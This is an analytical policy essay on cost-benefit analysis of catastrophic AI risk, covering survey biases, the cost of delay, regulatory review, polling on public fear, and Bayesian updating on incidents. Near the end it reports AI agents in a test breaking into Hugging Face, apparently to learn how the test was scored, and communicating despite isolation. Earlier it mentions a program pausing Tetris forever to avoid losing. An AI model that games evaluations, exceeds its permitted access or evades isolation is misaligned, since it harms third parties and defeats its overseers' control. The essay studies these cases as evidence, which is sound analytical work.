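The experts' estimates of AI risk may themselves come from vivid impressions. Lashkari lists the availability heuristic among several biases that could affect the survey of AI researchers. Another is probability compression, the tendency to move very small and very large probabilities towards the middle. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is extremely unlikely may answer 1% because it feels small, even if 1 in 100,000 would be closer to what they believe.

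Some evidence suggests that wording affects the answers. The median in the 2024 survey doubled when the question mentioned humans' inability to control AI, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, found that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey were implausibly sensitive to small changes in the questions.

Availability bias has been studied less in this context, and it could raise or lower estimates of the risk. AI safety researchers can easily recall systems that misbehaved, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Those examples may make disaster seem more likely than it is, but they are also evidence that designers struggle to specify what they want. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, and human extinction never has, so they may be subject to what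 Wiener calls the "unavailability" heuristic. The gap between the two groups therefore doesn't show which of them is biased.

Social pressure may matter too. Lashkari quotes two critics of the survey. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt says its organisers are running a "well-funded panic campaign". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, thinks many of the questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction. These criticisms are reasons to repeat the survey with different sponsors and wording. They don't show that the answers are too high, since researchers whose careers depend on AI may also have reasons to play down its dangers.

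### What a delay would cost

If a precaution slows AI down, the benefits people lose count as costs. Leaving them out would be one of the mistakes on Sunstein's list. The think tank IFP supports some preparation for AI that automates AI research, but warns that a decision to slow progress "should not be taken lightly".

Delaying advanced AI could cause a very large loss. Suppose AI would raise American incomes by 10% and prevent a tenth of the country's roughly three million annual deaths. A one-year delay would then cost about $3.1 trillion in income and 300,000 lives, worth another $3 trillion at $10 million each. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to make a catastrophe that killed all Americans at least 0.18 percentage points less likely. That is about a sixth of Ord's estimate of the risk over a decade, but several times the superforecasters' estimate.

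A high value of life therefore supports both caution and speed. Jones found in an earlier paper that if AI reduces mortality, it can be worth accepting a relatively large risk that it kills everyone. His two papers are compatible, because one is about whether to accept the risk and the other is about how much to spend on reducing it. Together, they give a reason to distinguish safety measures that delay AI from those that don't. Research that makes the same system safer costs only money, while a pause also deprives people of the system's benefits in the meantime.

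### Official analyses and White House review

The best-known official analyses of AI rules don't include calculations like these. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated companies' compliance costs in euros but mostly described the benefits for safety and rights in words. Negotiators later added the Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, so the assessment didn't cover them. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and estimated the burden in hours of paperwork.

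California's 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are a threshold for the law's duties, not an estimate of expected loss. Britain has no dedicated AI statute to analyse.

A US agency proposing a frontier AI rule would probably not need to put a precise figure on catastrophe, since Clinton's order allows unquantified benefits. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, says that agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during review and that OIRA returns fewer than 1%. In court, the agency would mainly have to show that its reasoning was not arbitrary. Sunstein has speculated that even a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis could survive without a figure for its benefits.

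The order requiring ten repeals for each new rule could be a bigger obstacle. An agency that wanted to impose $10 billion of costs on AI companies would have to find $10 billion of savings elsewhere, however large the disaster it hoped to prevent. The order exempts national security rules, so the outcome might depend on whether officials classified the AI rule as one. A president who wanted the rule could probably get it through review, and a president who opposed it could stop it even if the cost-benefit analysis was favorable.

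Review matters only if an agency proposes a rule. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts in three rounds in early 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they rated mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising options. They were more hopeful about voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks, neither of which would need White House review.

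## Is concern about AI catastrophe a public panic or an overdue response?

According to the cognitive argument, if people are panicking about AI, cost-benefit analysis should keep officials from adopting expensive rules that would achieve little. If people are ignoring a real danger, it should lead officials to act before the public demands it. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to show which mistake people are making, if either. The remaining evidence is about how the concern spreads, what changes it and what people do about it.

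### The case that it is a panic

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the bluntest case that the concern is a panic. Lewis lists earlier predictions of disaster, such as a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. He thinks the fear of AI comes from the fear of nuclear war, which really could have killed hundreds of millions of people, and from decades of films about science out of control. He argues that companies and commentators keep telling scary stories because they attract larger audiences than happy ones, and he calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings". The idea is close to Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade.

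*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a paper for the Abundance Institute, describes how the cycle began. Early articles about chatbots mostly covered copyright and cheating at school. Then in February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became one of the newspaper's most-read stories. Two open letters about the dangers of AI followed that spring, and by June Time magazine had "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. The paper's signs of a panic include religious language, constant references to *The Terminator* and a tendency to ignore trade-offs, which is also on Sunstein's list of errors. The paper concedes that calling the reaction a panic doesn't show that the technology is harmless.

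Critics disagree about who is behind the panic. In Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt blames a few billionaires connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. The movement has put $1.6 billion into hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI. These donors would be availability entrepreneurs in Kuran and Sunstein's sense. Kayser-Bril (2026), of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, blames the AI companies instead. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril argues that executives talk about extinction to distract from discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms. A European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the executives' warning and praising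 the voluntary rules that companies had designed for themselves.

These theories are hard to combine, because Weiss-Blatt thinks the warnings are meant to bring about strict regulation and Kayser-Bril thinks they are meant to prevent it. Each could be right about different people, but a bad motive doesn't make a warning false. Lewis's list of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any list of past extinction predictions will consist entirely of failures. He even counts a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure, because Covid killed 7 million.

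A better objection is that many of the warnings are vague. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, complained in RealClearWorld in February 2026 that the people who give them rarely explain how AI would cause a disaster. Without that explanation, an analyst can't judge whether a precaution would help.

### The case that it is overdue

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that people think human extinction would be bad but don't treat it as especially urgent. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Of those who did, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second. When the researchers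 asked people to consider the long-term consequences, these shares rose to 50% and 39%.

Caring more about deaths today than about a lost future isn't a mistake in itself. But the effect of a short reminder suggests that many people had not thought about the future, much as they overlook the costs of a policy they like.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of neglect. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause in the next century at 5%, but said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. When Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, above transport and car crashes but below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Americans didn't think the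 problem was hopeless, since 92% said humanity could reduce the risk.

If the risk is constant, 5% in a century is about 0.5% in a decade, or roughly five times an American's chance of dying in a car crash in that time. Someone who believes this and still ranks extinction below law and order seems to be underreacting to their own estimate, though they may prefer to help people who are suffering now, or doubt that governments would choose measures that work. The estimate may also be unreliable. In an older study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3% of people expected humanity to die out within 100 years. Stated priorities also depend on how the question is asked, since 63% agreed that extinction should be the very highest priority when the researchers didn't mention any alternatives.

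The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. These results are hard to reconcile with a public panic, at least before that summer, whereas at Love Canal residents were frightened enough to take two officials hostage.

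### Evidence or copying?

In a cascade, people infer a danger from other people's alarm. With AI they can hardly avoid this, because using a chatbot reveals little about whether a more powerful system could escape human control. Even so, people with more experience of AI have sometimes been more worried. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users don't seem to be more anxious about everything. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned, but the figure was 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

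Neither result shows that the worried people had better evidence. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. In an early 2026 YouGov poll, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about any technology ending the human race, almost the same as the 41% of all Americans.

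The growing political divide is better evidence of copying. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had watched the same technology improve, so if they had judged the evidence independently, their views should have moved in the same direction. In the Rutgers survey, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest hardly changed between late 2024 and August 2026, but the share of Democrats who were confident fell from 56% to 44% while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%.

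Many people are therefore probably taking cues from their own side, as Kahan's theory of cultural cognition would predict. Another possible explanation is that Democrats don't trust Donald Trump's government to control AI. The divide is much smaller on policy, where 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation. In a separate survey, Clearer Thinking found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

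A person who copies someone well informed may end up with an accurate belief. Still, an analyst should ask how many independent judgments the warnings reflect. If a hundred organisations took their view of AI from the same few donors, their agreement should count for much less than a hundred separate opinions. The criticism about copying is less convincing against the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, though they may also have influenced one another.

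### Do people say what they think?

Nobody seems to have run Kuran and Sunstein's paired surveys, one anonymous and one not, on AI catastrophe. The indirect evidence could fit people either exaggerating their alarm or concealing it.

Some people may exaggerate their fear of AI to pollsters, since a dramatic answer has no consequences for them. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey in which 53% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But using a chatbot doesn't prove that someone's fear is insincere, because one person's boycott wouldn't make extinction any less likely. The small number of voters who rank AI as an important issue is better evidence that the belief is shallow.

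People who work at AI companies have reason to hide their alarm, since speaking out could cost them their jobs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on resigning in September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly. Other employees may agree and say nothing, but a single resignation can't show how many. The pressure to keep quiet doesn't silence everyone, though. Within days of Coxon's resignation, a senior safety researcher still in the industry publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

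*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. In Kuran and Sunstein's theory, an availability cascade grows because people take others' alarm at face value, which that 26% did not do with the AI leaders' warnings.

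### Pictures or probabilities?

The share of Americans who appear to fear an AI catastrophe depends heavily on what the pollster asks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the highest figure in this table.

| Poll | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
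| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that questions about "concern" are ambiguous, because one person may answer according to how likely extinction is and another according to how bad it would be. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 could sensibly say "very concerned". Answers about likelihood can be ambiguous too. In the Politico poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, a probability far above the medians in surveys of experts. Some presumably meant it, but others may have been expressing dread.

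Experiments are a better test of whether concern follows probability. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its size, and 85% of them got at least two of three practice questions right. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among people who took the training and 12% among those who didn't. Yet the two groups gave extinction almost exactly the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues.

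In another experiment, participants first considered a danger to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction they would require before making its prevention the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change their priorities either. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that seeing the arithmetic will change people's minds. They resemble probability neglect, though without the strong fear that Sunstein thinks causes it. Coleman and colleagues also consider a kinder explanation, that people weighed likelihood and harm before anyone taught them to.

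Some evidence suggests that imagery matters. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to choose the most likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. They had seen pictures or had direct experience of all three. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that wonderful stories about superintelligent machines make them easy to talk about, but don't show that they are the greatest risk. Public fear isn't limited to scenarios like that of *The Terminator*, though. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and only 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

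Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of news stories about AI in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The stories about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe only slightly, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

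The experiments also tested Kayser-Bril's claim that extinction stories distract people from present harms. The editors of *Nature* had made a similar complaint in 2023, in an editorial that *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction. Participants rated present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the extinction stories seemed to make people think present harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

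This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time, but weaker evidence about governments. A voter can easily worry about both extinction and deepfakes, while a legislature has limited time to deal with them. Kayser-Bril is mainly concerned with what happened to the laws.

### What changed in 2026

Concern about AI catastrophe had risen and fallen before 2026. In November 2023, after the open letters and magazine covers, 43% of Americans told YouGov (2023) that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. A year later, 36% were. This decline looks like the way people drop earthquake insurance as they forget the last earthquake. But concern then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), a year before the incidents that made the danger easier to picture.

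Americans were becoming less happy with AI generally. In March 2026, 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that young adults' concern was still rising in June, with jobs among their worries.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August investigation that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Coxon resigned on 8 September. According to SmarterArticles, his resignation thread went viral, and CBS, the BBC and the Guardian reported his colleague's estimate of more than one in ten. People could now associate a danger that had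 been mostly theoretical with an attack, a whistleblower and a memorable number.

Several pollsters asked about AI within weeks. In the Politico poll of 13–15 September, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% to continue it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. Slower development and independent standards are fairly mild demands compared with evacuating a neighbourhood.

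These polls don't show how much the summer's events changed people's minds, because most of the questions differ from earlier ones. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, and the results barely changed. In September 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Because that question is about daily life, it may have missed a change in the fear of catastrophe. Later in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If vivid incidents were enough to frighten people, conservatives should also have become more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, but they didn't.

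### How much should a near miss count?

The break-in at Hugging Face is so vivid that it can make every danger from AI seem more likely, including those unrelated to hacking. It is also evidence that agents can attack a real company while pursuing a goal as trivial as understanding a test better.

How much this should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on how surprising the break-in would be if no catastrophe were coming. The rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

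new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the incident if it isn't)

Suppose an analyst in June put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If she thinks an incident like the break-in was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, the odds become 2 to 99, or about 2%. If she thinks the incident was almost equally likely in both, say 90% in the first and 80% in the second, her estimate rises only to 1.1%. Both answers are reasonable, and no data can show which is right.

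But she should make the adjustment only once. Availability bias leads people to react again to each new report of the same event. If the analyst doubled the odds for each of ten articles about the break-in, her estimate would rise from 1% to 91%.

Coxon's resignation shows what an insider believed, not what a machine did. Coxon may have known things that outsiders didn't, but so many people work at AI companies that somebody would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. The colleague's estimate of more than one in ten is another expert judgment, with the same weaknesses as those in the surveys.

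The break-in is more informative about smaller questions than about extinction. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated with one another. This is direct evidence against any company's safety argument that depends on keeping agents isolated, and in the formula by Ord and colleagues, it raises the chance that such an argument is flawed. Incidents like this may also be common enough for analysts to count. They could then check Jackson's prediction that AI accidents will be frequent and compare the cost of preventing them with the damage they do.

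A near miss can also give false reassurance, as past floods do to people who live on flood plains. After the break-in, officials might prepare for agents that hack websites and neglect dangers that look different, or conclude, because nobody died, that existing safeguards are good enough.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the June poll for The Argument, worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. If so, officials who want precautions have a reason to act while people are paying attention. A careful analyst would ask whether each proposal would have been worthwhile in June, then change only the figures that the break-in provides evidence about. The break-in may have made Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety more popular, but the case for it hardly depends on the news, because it needed only a tiny cut in the risk to be worthwhile. A one-year delay to advanced AI is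 a closer decision. In the earlier example, the delay had to reduce the risk by 0.18 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is 18% of a 1% risk but only 9% of a 2% risk, so it matters a great deal whether the break-in should double the analyst's estimate of the risk or barely change it.
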